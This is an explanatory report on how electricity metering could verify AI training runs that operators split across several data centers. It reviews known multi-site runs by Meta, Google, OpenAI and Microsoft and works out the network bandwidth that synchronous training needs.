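# Training one AI model across several of a cloud provider's data centers: what electricity readings can still detect

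## What a power meter can say about a training run

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. It lasts weeks to months and occupies many thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators draw power at a high and fairly steady rate, so a power meter at the edge of a data center registers a large run as a large load. The European Union and several American states now attach legal duties to models above a certain amount of training computation, and researchers have proposed power metering as one way for outsiders to check who is training what. This is simplest when one meter covers the whole run, but large cloud providers have begun to spread single runs over several sites, each a data center campus with its own grid connection and power meter. The meter at each site then registers only part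 of the run.

### Why training takes so many chips for so long

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in repeated steps. In each step, the accelerators process a new batch of text, work out how each parameter should change so that the model predicts that batch a little better, and apply the changes. The list of changes from one batch is called the gradient.

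Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a peak speed of 989 trillion calculations per second, and training runs typically achieve 30–40% of the peak. At 35%, a single H100 would need about 9,000 years to reach 10^26, while 100,000 of them would need about 33 days. xAI trained its model Grok 3 with roughly 4 × 10^26 calculations on at least 100,000 H100s. The same arithmetic gives 134 days for that run, reasonably close to the estimate of perhaps 120 days in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

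A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but a run stops making sense beyond 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who starts later with better hardware and methods will finish at the same time with a better model. Many recent runs lasted close to 100 days, and the longest that EPRI lists, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days. Because training time is limited, larger models need more chips running at once, and so more power. GPT-4 trained in early 2023 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts (MW). By August 2025, EPRI estimated that the largest runs drew 100–150 MW each and expected their power draw to multiply by 2.2 to 2.9 each year. At that pace, the largest runs would draw several hundred megawatts in late 2026.

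This load continues day and night, which is unusual. Engineers measure a load's steadiness by its load factor, the average draw divided by the peak. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) notes that a typical business, open by day and closed at night, has a load factor of about 0.5. Of 796 metered buildings with an average draw above 50 kilowatts (kW), only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Training power still varies within each step, because the accelerators first compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This rise and fall, roughly once a second, is called the iteration cadence. A meter that reports fifteen-minute averages smooths it away, but a faster one can detect it.

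### From the chip to the grid connection

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its server also contains processors, memory, fans and power converters. A standard server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per accelerator. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, so Parshall counts roughly 1 kW per accelerator. The network switches and management computers that connect the servers add some more, and the total is the site's IT load.

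Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which the site has to remove. In modern AI data centers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the hardware and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Pumps, chillers, fans and lighting also use power, and some is lost in conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the power entering the whole facility divided by the power reaching the IT equipment. EPRI gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 1 kW each, thus has an IT load of about 100 MW and draws 110–130 MW at the grid connection. Ostrovsky points out that less than half of a site's power goes to the accelerator chips themselves. The meter registers only the total, so a verifier (the outside party that checks what the data centers are doing) can see a higher reading on a hot afternoon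 because of extra cooling, even when the chips' workload hasn't changed.

Electricity travels over high-voltage transmission lines to substations, which step the voltage down and divide the power among local lines. A typical local line carries about 6 MW and a distribution substation 10 to 100 MW, so a site of several hundred megawatts has to connect at the transmission level. Meter error is small, with common accuracy classes from 0.1% to 0.5%. Power that never passes through the grid meter is a more serious gap. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis ran partly on its own gas generators while it waited for a larger grid supply. At a site like that, the verifier has to meter the generators as well.

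### Dividing one model among many accelerators

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the accelerators in a run cannot work through their own shares of the text separately and combine the results only at the end. Operators (the companies that run the data centers) have several ways of dividing the work and usually use more than one together.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same correction. Suppose two sites are training a model with a single parameter, currently 2.00. From its own text, site A calculates that the parameter should fall by 0.06, while site B calculates 0.02. The sites exchange these results, average them to 0.04, and both set the parameter to 1.96. If they skipped the exchange,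 site A would hold 1.94 and site B 1.98, so they would be training different models. A real model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so the sites exchange a much longer list of numbers.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers, which process the text one after another, among groups of accelerators. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next, and corrections travel back the other way. Several small portions of the batch are in progress at once, so no group sits idle for long.

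Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a single layer among several accelerators. The accelerators must combine partial results many times in every step, and each waits for the others. This requires very fast links, so operators normally keep tensor parallelism within one server or a few neighboring racks.

Data parallelism is the most natural way to split training across distant sites, because each site can process its part of the batch before it has to communicate. Training is synchronous if all sites exchange gradients and end up with the same model after every step. In low-communication training, each site takes many steps alone and exchanges updates only occasionally. The sites' models diverge between exchanges, and the operator accepts some loss of efficiency in return for much less network traffic.

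### The thresholds in law, and the appeal of electricity

Lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of how capable, and how risky, a model may be. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model "with systemic risk", once its training exceeds 10^25 calculations in total. The European Commission can change that number as technology changes. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The developer must publish a transparency report on release and notify the state of serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have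 also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A training run of 10^26 calculations uses about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming H100s that run at 35% of peak speed and draw 1 kW each, and a PUE of 1.3. Over 100 days, that is a constant load of about 43 MW. A run at the European threshold would draw about 4 MW over the same period, and newer, more efficient chips lower both figures. A run can therefore cross either legal threshold while drawing far less power than today's largest runs.

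Both thresholds count something that an outsider cannot observe directly. California's legislature seems to have had this in mind when it required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and to consider how far parties other than the developer could verify them. Verification matters even more for treaties between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a government might see a strategic advantage in breaking such an agreement, so the other side needs some way to detect violations.

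Most ways of checking a training run depend on the operator, who controls the chips that would log their own activity and employs the people an inspector would interview. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a power meter avoids this dependence. A verifier can clamp one onto the supply cable of an existing data center and secure it against tampering, without trusting the operator's hardware or staff. Monitoring through utility records, however, requires the utility's cooperation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) contrast this with satellite surveillance, which a country can carry out alone.

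### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Power readings can provide evidence about whether a site exists, whether it holds accelerators, and whether those accelerators are training one large model. Answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer another.

Much of the work on hidden data centers is about detecting that they exist. Parshall, for example, looks for undeclared clusters as small as 16 H100s on the American grid. Such a cluster draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 households, and stands out if it has its own meter. The largest data centers can be found without a meter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks the biggest campuses through satellite images and building permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by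 power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle first at about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW.

A heavy, flat load does not prove that a site holds accelerators. Cryptocurrency mines look much the same on a meter, and Koopmanschap and Barten report 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories with continuous processes also draw power around the clock. Identifying AI data centers therefore depends mostly on other evidence. Outdoor cooling equipment and backup generators help distinguish them from warehouses and factories, and public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

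A power meter does not show what a campus full of busy accelerators is computing. A constant load of 300 MW might come from one large training run or a hundred small ones. Operators may also use the same site to experiment, train, and serve finished models to users. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky shows estimates, final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development spending on computation, and much of the rest goes to experiments and models that are never released.

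Parshall draws a related distinction between "completeness", accounting for every chip that could train a model, and "correctness", confirming that known chips do what their owner declared. The paper addresses only completeness, so its encouraging results on hidden clusters do not carry over to a declared campus. On correctness, Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that it would be difficult to tell workloads apart by power consumption against a well-resourced state. Kimpson and colleagues have since built a detector that follows the iteration cadence and are considerably more optimistic, but they tested it on simulated power data. For a large cloud provider, only correctness remains in question, because its campuses and chip purchases are already known.

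### Small shares of large sites

Spreading a run across data centers makes that remaining question harder to answer, even when the operator has nothing to hide. Operators usually spread runs because they are short of power. The largest American power plant can generate around 7 gigawatts (GW), while a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run of that size could use the spare capacity of 23 existing gas plants, with data centers built near them and linked into a single cluster. Companies have already trained models across separate campuses on a smaller scale.

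A 240 MW training run would account for 30% of the load on a campus that draws 800 MW. If the run were split evenly across six such campuses, it would account for 40 MW at each, or 5%. A 43 MW run, just over the Californian threshold, would draw about 7 MW per campus when split the same way. That is less than 1% of each campus's load and not far above the 4 MW error possible with a 0.5% class meter.

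Even these figures overstate what a verifier can detect, because a training run changes the meter reading only by its added load, which is the power the equipment draws during the run minus what it would have drawn otherwise. Accelerators draw some power when idle and a good deal when answering users' questions. If an operator moves 40 MW of machines from serving users to training, the meter registers only the difference in power between the two uses.

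## Finding out which training runs have spanned several data centers

How much of a training run one meter records depends on how the operator divided the run, so it helps to know which runs developers have spread across sites, and how far apart those sites were. "Multi-datacenter training" can refer to neighboring buildings, campuses on opposite sides of a city, or sites in different states. Buildings that share a grid connection pose no new problem, because one meter still covers the whole run. Campuses across a city normally have separate meters but similar weather and often the same utility, while sites in different states may have different weather and different utilities.

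The strength of the evidence also varies. For a handful of leading models, the developer has described a finished run that spanned several data centers. In other cases, a company has tried the technique on a smaller scale or announced a network that could support it. Some well-known claims come from analysts who study construction sites and fiber contracts.

### Buildings a few kilometers apart

Meta has published the most precise account. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a single building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta has since run other jobs of that size across buildings. Each building holds tens of thousands of GPUs, so the Llama 4 run probably occupied two to ten of them. If the GPUs were all H100s, the run would have drawn at least 110–130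 MW.

The paper gives a range of tens to hundreds of kilometers for links between buildings in general, and puts this deployment at the lower end for delay. Its delay measurements allow a tighter estimate, because 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds and light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber. Even if the messages spent all that time in the cable, the buildings were at most about 17 km apart.

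Meta used data parallelism between the buildings and kept tensor parallelism inside small zones within each one. All the buildings worked through the same steps together. It is unclear whether they had separate grid connections. Buildings 15 km apart almost certainly would, but two on the same campus might share one. Llama 4 is the best-documented case of a run spread across data centers, but it may not have been difficult to detect for a verifier with a meter at the right substation.

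### Google's runs across data centers and cities

Google has been spreading runs across data centers for longer. *Gemini*, the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, says that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, was trained on a large fleet of TPUs across multiple data centers. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini*, the smaller Pro model needed only a fraction of Ultra's resources and finished training in weeks, so the claim about multiple data centers applies only to Ultra.

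Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collects public statements about large training runs, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as also describing "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096, and the superpods exchanged gradients synchronously, both within and between data centers. Google did not reveal how many superpods it used. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are also unclear.

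The best evidence about distance comes from a February 2025 interview, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*. Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google had trained Gemini 1.5 in several metropolitan areas at once. Dean added that the company's largest runs used many pods of TPUs in multiple metropolitan areas and could still be fully synchronous. Dean was well placed to know, but was speaking from memory, introduced the recollection with "I think", and named no places.

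Dean also remarked that a delay of 50 milliseconds between data centers hardly matters when each training step takes several seconds. He was presumably giving an example of a delay that synchronous training can tolerate, rather than the actual delay between Google's data centers. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) calculates that a signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States through fiber and come back, so an actual delay of 50 milliseconds would put Google's data centers farther apart than the two coasts.

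For Gemini 2.5, Google published more about the training system but no more about where the data centers were. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, distributed across multiple data centers. Even two pods would contain 17,920 chips. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the system dropped the affected group of chips and, after some tens of seconds, continued at about 97% of full speed while that group recovered. A fault in one data center therefore did not usually leave the others idle for long.

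Epoch AI interprets the Gemini 2.5 data centers as nearby buildings. Dean's remark about metropolitan areas suggests somewhat longer distances, though the two accounts may be compatible. Google has three campuses about 24 km (15 miles) apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, on the Nebraska-Iowa border, and another about 80 km away in Lincoln. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected these four to form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026, and another three campuses near Columbus, Ohio, to reach the same size by the end of 2025. Lincoln and Omaha are separate metropolitan areas, so a run across those four campuses would match Dean's description while spanning less than 100 km. The link to Gemini is only a guess, based on where Google was building and not on any statement about where a model trained.

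### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's later models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as its largest chat model so far. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a later discussion of the training run in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company needed more computing power, but "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to move to what he called multicluster training.

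This is a first-hand account of a finished frontier run, but the clusters may all have been at one site. A cluster is normally a set of accelerators on one fast network, and a large campus can hold several. Tootoonchian did not say how many clusters took part or where they were.

One hint comes from a paper that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI, on power swings in AI data centers. It describes large synchronous jobs that occupy most of a data center or even "multiple datacenters in the same grid". The phrase doesn't settle whether OpenAI's data centers were next door to each other or several states apart, because a single grid covers most of the eastern half of North America, including Wisconsin and Georgia.

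OpenAI has been more open about where it trains its recent models. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) names a site in Abilene, Texas, built with Oracle, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. OpenAI has trained several models with the new network protocol it uses at these sites, including a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The post does not report a run that used Abilene and Fairwater together. Most of it concerns traffic within a cluster, including a design that connects about 131,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches. The mention of both sites is therefore not evidence of a two-site run, since OpenAI may equally well have trained one model in Texas and another elsewhere.

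### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft has gone furthest in advertising the ability to train across long distances. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and connects to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. They are also in different regions, which is what cloud providers call groups of nearby data centers.

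Microsoft connects them with a wide area network (WAN) that it built for AI work and keeps separate from its ordinary traffic. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Earlier in 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a speech that Lockwood quotes that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second.

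Some of the company's language suggests that cross-country runs are already routine. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But the article does not name a model that trained in both places. In the same article, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, says of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. That seems to conflict with Dean's account of Google's runs, unless Russinovich meant regions much farther apart than Google's metropolitan areas. Either way, it is safer to treat Fairwater as announced capacity than as a completed run.

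A fast link also doesn't mean that the sites it connects are training one model in sync. Microsoft also presents the network as a way to send different kinds of work to wherever GPUs are free. Besides the initial training on text, it lists fine-tuning, generating synthetic data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. One site could generate the attempts while another updates the model. Both would be helping to train the same model, but they would exchange much less data than two sites that share gradients after every step, and their power use might not look alike.

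Analysts have inferred more than Microsoft has stated. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses and carry out training runs across the country. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel also said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, and that the actions of Microsoft and OpenAI suggested they had worked out how to train across data centers. Contracts of that size are good evidence that Microsoft wanted this capability, but they don't show when Microsoft first used it or for which model.

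### Trials over longer distances

Synchronous training has worked in a test over a distance comparable to Fairwater's. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Google has tried low-communication training in an experiment across four regions. Others have used DiLoCo, a low-communication method, to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which Transformer calls substantial but much smaller than a frontier model.

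Meta is preparing for longer distances as well. Li and colleagues expect the company's next generation of models to need millions of GPUs, in regions that may be more than 200 km apart. To test how training would work over such distances, they connected clusters of H100s through spools of fiber up to 500 km long. The clusters didn't have to be far apart, because a signal takes as long to travel through coiled fiber as through straight fiber. This is a sensible way to study delays, but neither the experiment nor Meta's plans can be counted as a training run across distant data centers until the company reports one.

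Trials matter to a verifier mainly because they show what an operator could do. They are less useful as a guide to how a real run would look on an electricity meter, because a trial can end within a few hours and may use only a small part of each site.

### Why operators spread runs

The companies give much the same explanation each time, that one location could not provide enough computing. Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough accelerators. Microsoft cites land and power, and describes spreading the work across locations as already necessary. Li and colleagues write that energy demand and grid constraints force Meta to expand across regions, and that power, grid and cooling limits determine how far apart its buildings are.

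Epoch AI describes why large loads are difficult for utilities to supply. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 MW or more takes over 55 months to process. A utility that agrees to supply several gigawatts to one campus has to invest in transmission lines, and it may not recover that money if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. Several smaller loads in different places are less risky because the utility can more easily find other customers for the power. Very large loads can also destabilize a grid, especially if their power use fluctuates. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances.

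The American grid has spare capacity, but it is scattered. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers if they reduced their power use for 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. An operator that wants to use this capacity has to build where it is available. Linking sites also lets a company keep expanding after a campus reaches its limit, and combine older supercomputers with new ones, as Microsoft intends to do.

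Developers still have reasons to avoid spreading a run across sites. Each added link can fail, and the software for coordinating and restarting the run becomes more complicated. Building in several states also requires several sets of permits. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get one, and to turn to distant sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW.

Today's largest runs are well below that size. In Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, a rack of 72 GPUs draws about 140 kW, so 100,000 GPUs would draw around 194 MW, not counting cooling. Several campuses now have more than 800 MW of IT power. A run of a few hundred megawatts could fit on any of them if the operator was willing to move other work elsewhere.

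The reason for spreading a run affects how visible it is. If a model is too large for any one campus, the operator will probably use most of the accelerators at each site, and the run will make up much of every meter reading. If two Fairwater sites each put 100,000 GPUs on the same job, it would draw nearly 200 MW at each site. If the operator is gathering spare machines from campuses busy with other work, the run may take up only a few percent of each campus. The companies' explanations mostly fit the first case, though Tootoonchian's could fit either. The accounts of Gemini, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 do not break down the computing by site, so the small shares in the earlier six-campus example remain hypothetical.

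No company, analyst or journalist describing these runs reports that an operator spread one across data centers to hide it. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because an operator hiding a run would not publish a technical report about it. But the known cases have an ordinary explanation, and the developers disclosed most of them voluntarily.

Transformer discusses concealment as a future worry, which two researchers it interviewed, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, considered overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could train a frontier model, even across several locations, and governments can follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. A network of small secret sites would also need a lot of new fiber, and the construction work would be hard to miss. The article adds that reinforcement learning may weaken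 the fiber argument because it needs less communication between sites.

These arguments don't help much with a large cloud provider, whose campuses are publicly known and would already be connected by fiber before the run began. A verifier would still have to work out which campuses were taking part.

### The cases by distance

| Distance between sites | Case | Reported scale | Who reports it | Strength of evidence |
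|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 17 km | Meta's Llama 4 | More than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings | Li and colleagues | Completed run; distance calculated from signal delay |
| About 24–80 km | Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska | About 1 GW, forecast for 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Analysts' inference; not tied to a named model |
| Different metropolitan areas | Google's Gemini 1.5 | Not given | Jeff Dean, to Dwarkesh Patel | Completed run; spoken recollection |
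| More than 200 km | Meta's next generation of models | Millions of GPUs | Li and colleagues | Plan |
| 1,000 km | Nvidia's two-site test | Model with 340 billion parameters | Epoch AI | Demonstration |
| About 1,100 km | Microsoft's Fairwater sites | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Microsoft; distance from GeekWire | Announced capacity; not tied to a named model |
| Not given; Epoch AI assumes nearby buildings | Google's Gemini 2.5 | At least 17,920 TPUs | *Gemini 2.5* | Completed run, described by the developer |
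| Not given | Google's Gemini Ultra | Superpods of 4,096 TPUs, number unknown | *Gemini* | Completed run, described by the developer |
| Not given; possibly one campus | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | More than one cluster | Amin Tootoonchian, quoted by Lockwood | Completed run, described by the developer |
| Not applicable unless a run used both sites | OpenAI's recent models at Abilene and Fairwater | Not given for any single run | OpenAI | Completed runs; no report that one was split |

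## Working out the network needed when sites synchronize at every step

Companies have linked, or plan to link, sites ranging from buildings within about 17 km of each other to campuses more than 1,000 km apart. Synchronous training can work at either distance if the link between the sites is fast enough. The speed required depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of each training step. With rough figures for both, an analyst can work out which of an operator's campuses could have trained a model together, and so which meters to examine together.

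### From local computation to a shared update

Suppose three sites are training one model with data parallelism. Each calculates a gradient from a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity, so all three finish at about the same time. The sites then need the sum of the three gradients, which they can get by passing partial sums around a ring.

Each site cuts its gradient into three equal portions. Site A sends portion 1 to B, which adds its own portion 1 and sends the sum to C. C adds its own portion 1 and then holds the total for that portion. At the same time, portion 2 travels from B through C to A, and portion 3 from C through A to B, so each site ends up with the total for one portion. The sites pass these totals around the ring until each has all three, apply the same correction to their copies of the model, and begin the next batch.

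In this example, each site sends four portions, which add up to four thirds of a gradient. With N sites, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N of a gradient, which is less than two gradients however many sites join. If the sites send half of the data clockwise and half counterclockwise, the traffic on each link in each direction falls to (N − 1)/N of a gradient. Two sites joined by a single link each send the equivalent of one gradient to the other. As a rule of thumb, then, every link carries one copy of the gradient in each direction at every step.

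Meta uses a ring for exchanges between its buildings, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Each GPU communicates with only two neighbors in the ring, which limits how much data moves at once over links already short of bandwidth.

### The exchange-time formula

The time for one exchange has two parts:

exchange time = (data sent ÷ bandwidth) + (fiber distance × 5 microseconds per km)

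The amount of data sent is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits per number in the gradient. Sixteen bits is a reasonable assumption for current models. Training systems have typically used 32 bits for this exchange, but ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that using 16 bits halved the traffic with negligible loss of precision. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a more recent model, describes a similar method in which GPUs send 16-bit numbers and add them at 32-bit precision.

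The distance term is based on the speed of light in glass, about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a ring that sends data both ways, the relevant distance is the whole circuit. For two sites, it is the round trip, because the sites first send each other partial results and then return the totals.

A fiber route can be much longer than the distance on a map. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two data centers about 1,000 km apart, although light needs only 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through fiber. The cable probably took an indirect route, and network equipment may have added some delay. An analyst who knows only the map distance should allow for perhaps twice the delay calculated from it.

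Each site calculates the gradient for the model's last layer first and can send it while calculating the others. If all of the communication overlaps with computation, the exchange adds almost no time to the step. Without any overlap, the step takes as long as the computation and the exchange together, so the formula gives the worst case, provided that the network works properly and the sites exchange the whole gradient in one go.

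### Epoch AI's 10 GW example

Epoch AI used this method to test whether 23 sites in the eastern United States, with a combined 10 GW of power, could train one model. The sites form a ring 4,800 km long. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for each exchange depends on how many tokens the model can usefully process in one batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the improvement is hardly worth the extra computation. Epoch AI estimated that limit at 1.1 billion tokens for this run by extrapolating from published research.

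| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 GPUs | 10 GW ÷ 196 kW per rack, with cooling | About 51,000 |
| Training computation | 51,000 racks at 30% of peak speed for 100 days | About 5 × 10^28 calculations |
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion | About 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | About 4.8 seconds |
| Data on each link | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | About 1.15 petabits |
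| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | About 0.19 seconds |
| Delay in the fiber | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Total exchange time | 0.19 + 0.024 seconds | About 0.22 seconds |

The exchange takes a little under 5% as long as the computation. Even if the two never overlapped, a 100-day run would grow to at most 105 days. Nearly all of the exchange time goes to sending the data, so moving the sites closer together would save very little time.

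A link of 6 petabits per second could carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and 15 times the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft gives for its AI network in a speech quoted in Lockwood's *multicluster training*. It is still cheap for a 10 GW project. Each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Burying the cable costs roughly $53,000 per km and the fiber another $6,700 per km, for a total of $290 million across the ring. Each site also needs about 240 switches, which add $120 million across the ring. The whole network costs about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to construct the data centers and $150 billion for the racks.

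That estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI leaves out amplifiers, which it expects to add less than $5 million, though this seems optimistic for 120 fiber pairs. Its list of costs also omits transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the 23 links would need about 345,000 of them. Even at $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the combined price of the buildings and racks. The network would cost several times more than Epoch AI estimated, but still be a small part of the budget.

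The batch size is a more important uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens, far below 1.1 billion. If the useful limit were half of 1.1 billion, each step would take 2.4 seconds, and the operator would need nearly 12 petabits per second to keep the exchange below 5% of that time.

The bandwidth needed also depends on the type of model. Epoch AI's is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, even though each token uses only 4 trillion. A dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, could have 4 trillion parameters and need the same amount of computation. The sites training it would need about 330 terabits per second, which is within the capacity Microsoft gives for its network.

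### A model with 2 trillion parameters

Today's models are much smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, has 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient is 32 terabits. If two sites complete a step every 5 seconds, each has to send the other 6.4 terabits per second on average.

A link with exactly that capacity would be too slow in practice, because the sites would have to send data throughout the step and they have no gradients to send when it begins. The next table shows how a faster link shortens the exchange, assuming that none of it overlaps with computation and ignoring the delay in the fiber.

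| Bandwidth in each direction | Time to send 32 terabits | Compared with 5 seconds of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 terabits per second | 5 seconds | 100% |
| 32 terabits per second | 1 second | 20% |
| 136 terabits per second | 0.24 seconds | 4.7% |
| 400 terabits per second | 0.08 seconds | 1.6% |

A link with 136 terabits per second is already for sale. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber connects two data centers 83 km apart at this speed, using only 12 strands of fiber. The guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds is too short to affect the figures in the table. Sites 1,000 km apart would add 10 to 20 milliseconds, or at most 0.4% of the step. A company much smaller than Microsoft or Google can therefore get enough bandwidth to train a model of this size synchronously across a metropolitan area.

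The same calculation can rule sites out. If two campuses had only 1 terabit per second between them, each exchange would take 32 seconds, so they could not train this model synchronously with five-second steps unless the operator compressed the gradients heavily. Longer steps require less bandwidth. Salpekar and colleagues report steps of about 20 seconds at Meta, which would lower the average to 1.6 terabits per second. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the step time as well as the model size, and to learn the link's capacity or observe its traffic.

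### Meta's measurements

Operators rarely build links between buildings that can carry everything the GPUs could send. Network engineers call this shortfall oversubscription. At a ratio of 1:8, the links can carry one eighth of the traffic the GPUs could produce at full speed. Li and colleagues give ratios of about 1:3 to 1:8 for Meta's buildings and expect 1:8 or worse between regions.

The researchers measured the effect on a dense model with 17 billion parameters, running on 64 H100s, and a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion, running on 128. For the larger model, they reduced the bandwidth between two clusters by switching off up to 44 of the 48 links. They also simulated a production run on 100,000 GPUs, because repeating one at full scale would have been far too expensive.

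The best way to divide the work depended on the model. Data parallelism sends the same amount of data over the slow links at each step, whatever the batch size. Pipeline parallelism sends intermediate results and corrections for every small portion of the batch, so a larger batch creates more traffic. The two methods performed similarly on the dense model until the ratio reached 1:4. At 1:16, data parallelism was 28% faster. Pipeline parallelism did better only when the batch was less than half its normal size.

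The mixture-of-experts model gave the opposite result. At 1:16 with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. Adding experts increases the number of parameters and therefore the size of the gradient, but not the size of the intermediate results passed between layers. The exchange-time formula assumes data parallelism, so it can overstate the bandwidth a mixture-of-experts model needs if the operator places different layers at different sites.

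Distance had a larger effect than the formula would suggest. In the simulation of 100,000 GPUs training a dense model, the researchers increased the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds (10 km of fiber) to 1 millisecond (200 km). Steps became 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism, even though one extra millisecond should hardly be noticeable in a step that lasts many seconds.

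The likely explanation is that the buildings made many separate exchanges per step instead of one large one. Meta's software exchanges data for each group of layers separately, and in one smaller simulation this meant 62 exchanges per step, each among 1,024 GPUs. Every exchange adds the delay again, and each message is small, so the GPUs spend much of their time waiting. An operator can avoid most of this waiting by adding up the gradients within each building first and sending only the result to the others. In Meta's tests on the dense model, this arrangement made steps 7% faster at a ratio of 1:16. It was slightly slower when bandwidth was plentiful, because it used more memory and forced each GPU to work on smaller portions of the batch.

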